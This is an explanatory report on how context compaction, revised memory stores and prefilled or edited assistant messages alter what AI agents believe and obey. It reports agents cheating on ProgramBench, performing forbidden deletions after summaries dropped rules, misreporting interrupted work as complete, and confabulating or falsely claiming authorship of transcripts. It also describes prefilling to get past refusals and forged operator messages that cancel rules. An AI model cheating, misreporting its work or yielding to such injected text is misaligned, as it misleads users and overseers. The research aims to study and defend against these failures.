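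A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation, however. Agents in the ProgramBench runs sometimes cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the omission, because an agent already copying the original has little reason to write the ban into its summary. The evidence that a missing rule changes behavior comes from Chen's edited summaries and the compliance tests by Wang and colleagues.

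### When a summary changes what it keeps

Suppose the mailbox agent writes, "These 1,900 messages are probably newsletters, but I have only checked the senders." The summary might read, "Found 1,900 newsletters." This keeps the number and the topic but omits that the agent was unsure and had checked only the senders. The agent could then delete all 1,900 messages, including a few hundred from real people.

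Summaries can misattribute statements in the same way. If one of the emails asks the reader to delete earlier messages from the sender, a compactor could write "Request: delete earlier messages from this sender." In the original history, the request was part of a tool result and had no authority over the agent, but in the summary it looks like an instruction from the user.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, a case report from July 2026, describes a third kind of alteration, in which a summary records interrupted work as complete. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The terminal showed results for the first two queries, but a timeout killed the script before it saved them. The compaction summary listed both queries as completed and gave their results. A different Claude model, running in a new session, treated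 the summary as correct, and so did the user until they opened the output file and found no successful queries in it.

The results appeared on the screen, so a summary of the visible text would naturally include them. But the summary left out that the script had ended with an error code before writing its file. The report recommends that a summary keep each command's exit code next to its output and mark the output of failed commands as unconfirmed.

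This is one incident from one user, and part of it remains unclear. The output file contained eleven failed queries, although the script supposedly died before it could write anything. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* lists three further incidents from the same two days, but in those the model trusted outdated or incomplete information in its context, and no summary had changed anything. The case shows that a summary can report an interrupted step as finished, but not how often this happens.

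Two measurements suggest that outright contradiction is rare. Of the 269 constraints in the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found only 3 that a summary contradicted, compared with about 50 that it left out. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them about 37-fold, and asked about 20 of them. The model answered 8 correctly and replied that the other 12 were no longer available. It gave no wrong answers. (A summary that short has room for only about 55 of the facts word for word. The model may have grouped similar facts together, or already known some of them.)

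Neither test would detect subtler changes. The judge for the coding sessions counted a constraint as preserved if the summary stated or clearly implied it, so "the user prefers to be asked first" might pass for "never delete without asking". It also didn't check for claims that the summary had added. The drug test is further limited as a guide to agents because its questions pointed to the missing facts, which let the model notice that it didn't have them. An agent about to delete newsletters isn't asked whether it needs confirmation. The section on belief discusses what the agent should infer when a summary doesn't mention confirmation.

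Leaving words out can also change the meaning of what remains. LLMLingua-2 shortens text by deleting the words it scores as least informative. When Zerhoudi and colleagues used it to halve the length of a passage beginning "Patient is allergic to penicillin. Never prescribe", it deleted "Never", which reversed the instruction.

Leaving out a rule may likewise change how the rest of a summary reads, as it did with "clear out" in the mailbox example. Chen offers this as the reason DeepSeek did the forbidden thing more often after compaction (59%) than when the session had never contained a rule (37%). The summary presented the forbidden request as normal pending work. But with 27 sessions in each group, the difference is only six sessions, and five of the other six models did the forbidden thing less often after compaction. The experiments described here give no rates for lost hedges or lost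 attribution.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking the compactor to keep the rules is not enough. Salle and colleagues prompted GPT-5.3-Codex to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist", and it still dropped nearly everything. A better prompt can help, as OpenClaw's did with GPT-5.4-mini, but the same prompt did badly on the long chats. The more successful methods do not rely on the compactor to preserve the rules.

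Chen's method, constraint pinning, keeps an exact copy of each rule outside the part of the history that the compactor rewrites. After every compaction, the program reinserts the copy and checks that it is there. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% in all seven models. Pinning didn't make the agents refuse too much. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as email to a colleague, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an uncompacted history. The method still worked when the program pinned 15 irrelevant rules along with the relevant one.

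Pinned rules were weaker against a recent message that imitated the operator and claimed to cancel them, and agents broke the rule in 17% of sessions. When the program labelled the rule as coming from the operator and not open to change by later messages, the rate fell only to 10%. Chen argues that the problem can't be solved inside the text because the model has no reliable way to tell a real update from an imitation, and that it would need to receive the operator's changes through a separate channel.

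Pinning also requires finding the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint it found to a list, which the program places after the summary. In the three kinds of history, the list contained between 90% and 95% of the rules, and the share of obedient choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor needed at most 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens because it skips tool results and the agent's own messages, but this also means it will miss a rule that reaches the agent through a document. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the list only grows, so if the mailbox user looked through the newsletters and wrote "fine, delete them", her original ban would presumably stay on the list next to her approval.

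Zerhoudi and colleagues sort the whole text by type instead. Their program copies safety rules and step-by-step procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. If the rules and procedures alone don't fit in the available space, the program reports this rather than dropping any. The method kept 100% of safety rules when the text was cut to half its length, 80% when it was cut to a tenth, and 96% over five rounds. It kept only about half of the facts and preferences. The 100% figure is partly true by definition, because the program copies whatever its classifier labels as a rule, and the researchers used classifier labels to decide what counted as a rule.

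The classifier is therefore the weak point. GPT-5.4-mini recognized every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as plain statements, such as a patient's allergy. The researchers raised this to 90% by asking whether removing a line would make some action unsafe. The mailbox rule "Mail from the accountant looks like a newsletter" is also a plain statement, and an agent that loses it may delete the accountant's mail.

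A simpler method is to leave the beginning of the history unchanged. Chen compared four ways of shortening a history, and the only one with no violations kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. Keeping only recent messages was the worst, with a 38% violation rate. Keeping the oldest turn adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't protect a rule that the user adds later in the session.

Salle and colleagues saved the full transcript to disk, which preserved everything the summaries dropped, and noted the file's location in each summary. Scores didn't improve on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. They didn't report whether the file helped agents keep to the rules. An agent has no reason to search the file when the summary reads smoothly and shows no sign that anything is missing. A saved transcript is more useful to a person or a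 separate program, which can compare it with the summary before the agent continues.

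## Memory stores that are revised over time

Notes in a memory store can survive compaction and carry over into later sessions. But agents and background programs rewrite notes as new information arrives, and a note that was correct at first can become wrong after a few revisions. The harm depends on who may overwrite a note and whether the original wording still exists.

### MemGPT

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way for a model to work with more text than fits in its context window, which for GPT-4 at the time held only about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short messages. Operating systems run programs that don't fit in a computer's working memory by moving data to and from the disk. MemGPT does the same with the context window and lets the model decide much of what to move. The company Letta has since developed the design further.

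The model's context has three parts:

- System instructions explain the memory system and list the functions the model can call. The model can't change them.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for key facts about the user and about the persona the agent adopts. The model can change it, but only by calling a function.
- The message queue holds recent messages, function calls and results. Its first entry is a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

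Two databases sit outside the context. Recall storage holds the conversation's original messages, and archival storage holds any other text worth keeping, such as documents or longer notes.

When the context is about 70% full, the program adds a system message warning of "memory pressure". The model can then copy important information from the queue into its working context or the archive. When the context is full, the program evicts a batch of messages, about half the window, and creates a new summary from the old one and the evicted messages. This is the same nested summarizing as in repeated compaction, but the evicted messages stay in recall storage indefinitely, where the model can still search them.

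The model makes its changes by writing function calls. A program checks each call, carries it out, and returns the result or an error message. Search results arrive at the end of the queue, one page at a time. The model can request another turn immediately, so it can search, read the results and save a note before answering the user.

In the mailbox example, the memory warning would give the model a chance to copy "do not delete anything until I confirm" into its working context. If the model didn't, the summary could omit the rule, but recall storage would still hold the user's original message.

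Packer and colleagues tested the design on chats in which the same two people talked over five sessions, asking the model questions that each referred back to one of the sessions. GPT-4 answered 32% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary, and 92.5% when it could search the original chats through MemGPT.

But the questions made searching an obvious step. In ordinary use, an agent may not know that a crucial fact is in storage, a problem that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness". In a test with Wikipedia articles, MemGPT did search, but it often stopped before it had gone through all the results.

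### Who can write and overwrite

Letta's version of the working context is the memory block, a labelled section of text that is always in the agent's context. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, the agent, developers and outside scripts can all edit a block, and several agents can share one. An update through Letta's interface replaces the block's whole text, and if two writers change a block at the same time, the later update erases the earlier one. Developers can make a block read-only for the agent, which would suit a standing constraint.

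In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Letta moved memory editing from the primary agent, which talks to the user, to a background agent. The primary agent can search old messages but can't edit the memory in its own context. The background agent can run on a different model, and Letta suggests a stronger, slower one because no user is waiting for it. Letta said it made the change because MemGPT forms memories piecemeal, so they "may become messy and disorganized over time".

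Letta supports the method with a research paper, *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), which mostly measures how accurately models answer for a given amount of computing, for example on math problems. Those results don't show whether a rewritten note still matches what a user said.

A later Letta design stores memory as files in git, a version-control system programmers use for code. As Letta's *Context Repositories* explains, git records every change along with a message describing it. Background agents can also revise these files, but the old text remains recoverable.

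Anthropic's file-based memory tool leaves storage and version history to the developer. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the interface automatically adds an instruction that includes a warning to the model that its context "might be reset at any moment". Anthropic also hosts memory stores itself. According to its *Using agent memory*, both the agent and developers can edit files in these stores, and the server saves a version after every change. It keeps versions for 30 days, but keeps the recent versions of an existing file for longer.

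Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that reads a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store. The job merges duplicates and replaces "stale or contradicted entries" with the latest value. The old store stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

Keeping the latest value works well when a user changes her address, but less well for a rule and an exception to it. If the mailbox user says "ask before deleting anything" in May and "delete the March newsletters" in June, the second instruction permits one deletion and leaves the rule in force. A background process that treats the two as a contradiction would keep only the second instruction and discard the rule.

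| Design | Who writes | Who may overwrite | What survives a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | The agent | The agent | The original messages |
| Letta's memory blocks | The agent, developers and scripts | Any of them, unless the block is read-only for the agent | The conversation, though Letta's guide mentions no history of block edits |
| Letta's background agents | The background agent | The background agent | The conversation |
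| Letta's git-based memory | The agent and background agents | The same agents | Every saved version |
| Anthropic's memory tool | The agent, through the developer's program | The agent and the developer | Whatever the developer keeps |
| Anthropic's memory stores | The agent and developers | Both, unless the agent's access is read-only | Versions for 30 days, some for longer |
| Anthropic's dreams | A background job | Nobody, since the job writes a new store | The whole old store |

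### Context collapse and slower decline

A model that rewrites its whole memory at every step can lose most of it at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this "context collapse". They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model maintains a file of strategies and lessons. The model was being tested on AppWorld, which uses simulated everyday apps such as email. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the file in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any memory.

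That is a single case, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. As a remedy, Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose keeping the memory as separate numbered entries. A model writes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single step regenerates everything. But a clean-up step still removes entries that appear similar in meaning, and it might treat "delete newsletters" and "delete newsletters while I'm on leave" as duplicates.

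Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured damage that builds up over repeated updates. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. Each puzzle requires working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The model then wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles.

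When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in one update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. Some decline is likely by chance when researchers pick puzzles a model has just solved, but chance would have affected both versions.

The researchers also let a coding agent manage its own memory and freely inspect, revise and delete entries. They ran it on four models and measured accuracy on the same kind of puzzle.

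| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each drop from the best score may be noise, since the highest of many measurements tends to include some luck. The comparison with no memory is more reliable. After 400 steps, the memory still helped Claude and made no difference to GLM, while the other two models performed worse than with no memory.

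Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found declines in seven published memory systems, each in at least one setting. The systems included Letta and Mem0, a library whose 2025 design has a model add, update or delete individual entries. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so prompt length didn't cause the declines. Automatically improving the prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy by telling the model to distrust its memory.

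Rewritten memory wasn't always worse than raw records. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% with the numbered-entry method when it had correct solutions to learn from, compared with 73% with the full logs of earlier attempts. GPT-5-Mini scored 10% with the same method, below its 14% without memory. All these tests measure whether lessons help with later tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about notes on a user's wishes.

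### Overwriting compared with append-only notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 was allowed to do when it updated its notes, to find out which part of updating causes the damage. They kept the puzzles and their order the same.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
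| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Append-only notes raised accuracy by 6.8 points over notes that could be overwritten. Hiding the old notes from the writer added another 20 points, which suggests that earlier mistakes spread mostly by influencing new notes. These figures don't fit well with the paper's claim that overwriting is the most damaging single step. Deleting notes also helped, perhaps because it removed bad ones.

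Hiding the old notes would be a poor choice for a user's preferences. If the user writes "shop promotions count too", the agent needs the existing note to know what they count as. Keeping raw records avoids the problem but takes more and more space, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary.

### Lost conditions, dates and doubts

In the same experiments, rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, repeated lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks where the agent had to clean the object first. The researchers compare this to how people's memories of particular events turn into general knowledge with retelling, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied in *Remembering* (1932).

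*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) comes closer to a retelling experiment with models, following memories through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation. Over the rounds, the memories increasingly misstated when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or already real. Such errors can also appear the first time a model writes something down. In one case, a woman's plan became a note that she "is actively building" an academy.

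In the same study, a distorted memory was almost as harmful as a missing one. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the agent's failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the information. Large effects are unsurprising when the answer depends on one stored fact.

Grammar can also signal that a fact is temporary. A user who writes "I'm working from Lisbon" probably means for now, but a note that reads "User works from Lisbon" sounds permanent. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tests whether memory systems preserve this kind of evidence. It also cites Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), which found that consolidation can remove hedges and turn tentative reports into facts that guide later actions.

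Developers may not notice any of this from an agent's ordinary answers. As *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out, an agent that has lost a fact may decline to answer or confidently give a different answer. Detecting the loss requires asking the agent about things it should still know.

### A preference revised three times

Suppose the mailbox user normally wants to confirm every deletion but makes an exception while she is on leave. The agent saves a note, which it or a background agent then overwrites three times.

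| Date | What happens | The note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The user writes, "I'm on leave until June 20. Until then, delete newsletters without asking me." | "Until June 20, while the user is on leave, delete newsletters without asking." |
| June 8 | She adds, "Shop promotions count as newsletters." | "While the user is on leave, delete newsletters and shop promotions without asking." |
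| June 15 | She adds, "So does the building manager's bulletin." | "While the user is on leave, delete bulk mail without asking." |
| July 2 | A background agent tidies the notes. | "The user wants bulk mail deleted without asking." |

Each revision looks reasonable by itself. On June 8 the end date seemed redundant, since the note still mentioned the leave. On June 15 "bulk mail" replaced a longer list of three categories, though it could also cover the accountant's mail that looks like a newsletter. By July 2 the user was back at work, so the background agent removed the outdated words about her leave when it should have removed the whole permission. The next day the agent deleted mail without asking, almost two weeks after the permission had ended.

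With append-only notes, the file would contain all four entries with their dates. An agent reading it on July 3 could see from the first entry that the permission expired on June 20, but it would have to read every entry and work out how they fit together. If the program retrieved only the best match for "bulk mail", or if the agent followed the newest entry, the result would be the same as with overwriting. Labelling each entry with its source would help, because the July 2 entry doesn't come from anything the user wrote.

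Append-only notes also can't restore what the first note left out. If the agent had left the end date out of its June 1 note, only the user's original message would contain it. MemGPT would still have that message in recall storage, and a search for "leave" should find it.

A version history offers weaker protection here, because an agent that opens the file sees only the latest text. In Anthropic's hosted store, someone would have to request the old versions separately. The version from June 1 would be 31 days old by July 2, so it might be gone unless it still counted as recent.

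### Whether an agent's own notes are safer

An agent's own notes can leave out facts it will need, even though it took part in the conversation and may know better than another writer what will matter later. The agent that writes a note has information that the agent reading it lacks. On June 8 the conversation still contained the end date, so leaving it out of the note seemed harmless, but by July the agent had only the note.

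The writer's task may also differ. MemGPT's model saves notes when messages are about to leave its context, and has to predict which of them will matter. Letta's background agents have a broader task. Their default instructions, quoted in the post *Optimizing `memory_persona` block* on Letta's forum, are to "Consolidate memories into more concise blocks", identify patterns in the user's behavior and make inferences. Their notes can therefore contain conclusions that the user never stated.

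When a background process revises a memory store, an agent's notes may come from other agents' sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes dreaming as a way to share what several agents have learned, including preferences common to a team. A preference in one agent's memory could therefore have come from one of the user's colleagues.

A note's wording is a poor guide to who wrote it. For example, one of Letta's code samples creates a memory block that reads "My name is Sam, the all-knowing sentient AI," a sentence the developer types before the agent has run.

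The available experiments don't support a general preference for self-written text. In Chen's test of compaction, DeepSeek broke the rule far more often with its own summaries than with GLM's. But when Zhang, Lin and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano repeatedly update good notes written by GPT-5.4, the notes became less useful to all three models that relied on them. That experiment doesn't separate the effect of a weaker writer from the effect of repeated updates. Still, the writer's skill and instructions probably matter more than whether the writer and reader are the same model.

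A log of edits gives better evidence of authorship than the text does. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field where the server records, at the time of each operation, who performed it. This field would show whether an agent's session or a developer made the change on July 2, but it wouldn't show which of the user's messages, if any, the new wording came from. Checking the note against her wishes would still require the original transcript.

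## Prefilled and edited assistant messages

Unlike summaries and memory notes, which look like records of a conversation, an assistant message looks like something the agent wrote, even though a developer can write one just as easily. In 2026, researchers tested whether models notice when someone else has written their messages. Some models sometimes do, but they rely on cues that are often misleading.

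### How a model continues text it didn't write

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. If $x$ is the conversation and $a$ is a prefill, the probability of a continuation $y$ of $n$ tokens is

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, a, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

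The formula does not depend on who wrote $a$, so the model would continue the same tokens with the same probabilities if it had produced them itself.

An older version of Anthropic's interface had developers send the whole conversation as a single string, with a label in front of each turn. The string ended with the assistant's label, and the model continued from there. Developers could prefill the reply by adding a few words after that last label. The current interface takes a list of messages instead, but the model still processes them as one sequence of tokens.

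Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier guide for developers, has an example in which the user asks for Claude's favorite color. The developer starts the reply with a disclaimer, followed by "it would be green because", so the model has to explain a choice the developer made. It will probably give a sensible reason, and a user who sees the joined text can't tell that the reason came after the choice.

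However, a prefill doesn't fully determine what follows. In one experiment, the prefill praised color-coded folders and stopped partway through a sentence comparing them with text labels. Claude Opus 4.5 finished the sentence and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels".

### Openings, earlier turns and inherited turns

A prefilled opening makes the model continue a sentence or argument that someone else began, and the easiest way to continue is to agree with it.

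An invented or altered earlier turn is complete and followed by a user message, so the model starts a new reply and can contradict that turn without breaking off mid-sentence. But the turn can affect many later replies, whereas a prefill mainly affects the reply it begins.

A model can also inherit turns from another model. Nobody has invented or altered these. They are an accurate record of what the agent wrote and did, but a different model was running it at the time. For example, an operator might start a mailbox session on an expensive model and switch to a cheaper one for the routine filing. If the first model wrote "I'll check with you before deleting anything", the second finds that promise in its history under its own role. (Whether the promise binds it is a question for the section on instructions and approvals.)

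The switch can also happen automatically. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that when Fable 5.1's safety filters decline a request, the developer can have another model answer it. Older Claude models can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so they receive its replies and actions without the reasoning behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a conversation keeps other models' reasoning when it switches to Claude Fable 5.2, but loses Fable 5.2's reasoning when it switches away. The interface drops those thinking blocks without returning an error.

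### Why developers write in the assistant's place

Most prefills were short and practical. An opening brace made the model start a JSON object immediately, with no introduction for the developer's program to strip out. In role-play, a character's name in square brackets helped keep the model in character.

Edited turns have other uses, including two mentioned in the first section, redacting a card number and inserting invented exchanges as examples of tone. A program can also repair a failed turn. If an agent's tool call lacks a closing bracket, the program might correct the call in the history so that the model doesn't repeat the mistake.

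Safety testers write assistant messages because some situations rarely arise on their own. To find out whether a model would continue sabotaging a project, they need a history in which the sabotage has already begun. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used 500 invented transcripts of agents doing things like sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript off just before one of its later harmful steps and had the tested model write the next message. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model.

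GPT-5.2's result could mean that the model corrects course when it finds itself doing something wrong. The model could also have recognized the earlier messages as someone else's and ignored them, in which case the test is weak evidence of what it would do after starting the misconduct itself. The researchers therefore set out to measure how well models recognize such messages.

### The end of prefilling on newer Claude models

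Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with its Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says this is because newer models follow instructions well enough that most prefills are unnecessary. It doesn't mention misuse, although prefilling is a common way to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

The change came in stages. In late 2025, Anthropic already disallowed prefills with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before answering. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model it released in October 2026, can also reject them.

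Anthropic lists a replacement for each common use:

| Purpose of the prefill | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | A feature that restricts the reply to a structure the developer defines |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request in the user message |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the interrupted reply |
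| Reminding the model of something in a long conversation | A reminder in a user message, or information supplied by a tool or during compaction |

An operator who can't begin the agent's next reply with "Since you have confirmed, I will now delete" can still edit the conversation history to add a complete earlier message with the same statement.

Several of the replacements move text from the assistant role to the user role. This could cause a different problem, because a user's words have authority over the agent and its own earlier words mostly don't. It can happen unintentionally, as in Agno, a framework for building agents. Agno's *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message* explains that the framework detects Claude models from 4.6 on and adds a user message whenever the conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message. The default message is "continue".

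This is usually harmless. But suppose the mailbox agent's last message is "I found 1,900 old newsletters. Shall I delete them?" and the program calls the model again before the user has replied. The history would then appear to show her answering "continue". Developers can change the wording, and it would be safer to state in the message that it is automatic.

Some products were slow to adapt. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained on a Google forum that more than 70% of requests were failing. The post, titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, included the error message that the conversation "must end with a user message".

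### An experiment with tea-or-coffee questions

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues needed questions on which a model has a stable preference but no moral stake, because a model that rejects an inserted message about seizing power may simply object to the content. They had GPT-5 write about 1,500 questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?", each in seven wordings. They kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

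They then inserted text that favored one of the two options, in three ways:

- Thinking: the reply begins with a few sentences of reasoning that lean toward an option and stop mid-sentence.
- Direct answer: the reply begins with about 25 words in favor of an option, also unfinished.
- Past turn: the history contains a complete earlier answer, and the user then asks for one final choice.

After the model replied, the researchers asked whether all of its earlier content was its own, a measure they call detection. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They also recorded whether its final choice went against the inserted text, which they call resistance.

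They report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of foreign text flagged} + \text{share of own text accepted}\right)$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on the kind of insertion. It never flagged an untouched conversation, but it detected only 35% of inserted direct answers, 34% of inserted thinking and 9% of inserted past turns.

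In these trials, Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text itself, but in separate conversations where the researchers instructed it to argue for a given option. Its usual answer, "me", was therefore wrong about what it had written in the current conversation, though it named the right model.

Of the eight models in this experiment, only three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash flagged insertions more often than chance. The experiment required models that accept prefills, which excluded the newest Claude models, so current systems may do better or worse.

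### How the question changes the answer

Opus 4.5 did much better when the researchers changed how they asked the question. When the inserted thinking opposed its preference, its balanced accuracy in this comparison was 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and what signs to look for, and 96% when the model could reason before answering. For past turns, the same two changes raised balanced accuracy from near chance to about 70%.

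Accuracy fell for every kind of insertion when the question instead left out any mention of tampering and only asked whether the model had written every word. An agent in ordinary use gets no such question, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what it will notice.

The 96% may also be partly due to how the test was set up. To insert reasoning into a Claude reply, the researchers had to start it with a visible tag that marks the text as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when answering a casual question. In the traces where it detected inserted thinking, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure of this kind, and only 25% mentioned the style.

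An operator could instead use the system prompt to warn the agent that someone may have inserted text. When the researchers tested this, detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the past-turn test, the warning also led Opus 4.5 to abandon genuine earlier answers in 12% of cases, up from 1%. A working agent could similarly drop a plan it had good reasons for.

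### Noticing and resisting

A model that notices foreign text doesn't necessarily resist it, and a model can resist without noticing. Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are the figures for Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its preference:

| Inserted text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
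|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

With direct answers, the model usually went along with the text and disowned it only when asked afterwards. With past turns, it often returned to its own preference but still accepted the earlier answer as its own.

The two measures weren't completely independent. Going by these figures, Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the thinking insertions it flagged and just under 40% of those it didn't. This may not mean that noticing helped it resist. The question about authorship came after the reply, so a model that had just reversed itself could infer tampering from the contradiction. In one trace, Opus 4.5 explained that its thinking had favored saltwater while its answer was freshwater. Contradictions of this kind appeared in half of its explanations for flagging a past turn.

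The content of inserted text mostly affects whether the model resists it, while the style mostly affects whether the model detects it. The odds that Opus 4.5 resisted were about 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it agreed. When another model had reworded the text, the odds of detection were nearly five times higher, but resistance hardly changed.

A check based on style fails when the false text imitates that style. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 five of its own ordinary answers to imitate when it wrote the false text. Detection fell from 34% to 6% for thinking and to zero for direct answers and past turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the best at detecting inserted thinking, but its rate fell from 89% to 4%.

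At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the inserted text in the dialect of a 17th-century pirate. Sonnet 4.5 flagged almost all of it, Opus 4.5 flagged 93%, and Haiku 4.5 flagged 37%. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Coder flagged essentially none, even though the history showed them answering questions with "arrr" and "matey". Those two models may not consider style when asked about authorship. A strange style can also lead a model to play along, so the figures may understate its ability to recognize inserted text.

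### Explaining an answer it never gave

Models that don't notice an insertion sometimes make up a motive for it. In one past-turn trial, Opus 4.5's history contained an invented answer in which it preferred a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflowers and commented that its first answer, which it had never given, had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

The researchers found the same thing when they repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes questions, on ethics and on statements about matters such as gaining power. With inserted thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time, compared with 49% for the everyday questions, but its detection accuracy dropped from 67% to 53%, close to chance. In one case, an inserted answer condemned waking a niece for school because children need sleep. The model reversed this answer and blamed itself for "overthinking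 it to an absurd degree".

This result is reassuring for safety in one respect, because the model rejected bad content without knowing where it came from. But its account of its own past was false. If a user asks the agent why it made an earlier decision that actually came from an inserted turn, the agent may invent a plausible reason.

### Authorship in long agent sessions

Preferences about gardens are far from the work agents usually do. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues therefore had six models complete coding tasks, other tool-based tasks and ordinary chats. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They then gave each model the finished transcripts and asked whether it had written the assistant messages. The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the models, with a plain question and with one that explained prefilling in detail.

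| Model | Coding, plain | Coding, detailed | Chats, plain | Chats, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 77% | 52% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 86% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 58% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

No model does well everywhere. Opus 4.5 does well on coding sessions but no better than guessing on chats, while GPT-5.2 shows the reverse. A general ability to recognize its own work should carry over from one to the other. The Claude models had a slightly easier task because their tests excluded transcripts by other Claude models.

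Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of why a "not me" answer can be worthless. It gave that answer for almost every coding session, including most of the successful ones it had completed itself. Its accuracy with the plain question was 54%, which means it answered "not me" only about 9 percentage points more often for other models' work than for its own. With the detailed question it scored 86%, so it had some ability to tell its own work from other models' that the plain question didn't bring out.

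Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more willing to claim sessions as their own when those sessions had ended in success. After reading one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and its tests had passed, Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini had only the transcript, so it could not have remembered this. An agent that judges authorship this way would be least suspicious of an inserted turn that reports success.

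Other judgments depended on stray formatting. When the test software reloaded saved conversations, it added tags containing scrambled-looking data to GPT-5.2's messages, which the models could see but people viewing the transcripts could not. In one case, Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" and gave as a reason that it wouldn't insert hidden tracking data into its replies. Removing the tags changed how often it gave that answer by 24 percentage points in chats. The shift in coding sessions was smaller and in the opposite direction.

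In a real product, a model might likewise mistake its own replies for someone else's if the operator's software adds an identifier to every assistant message it stores.

The safety test from earlier in this section produced the highest raw figure. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts that showed an agent misbehaving. But a model that denied every bad action would do just as well on this test, because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving and so couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct.

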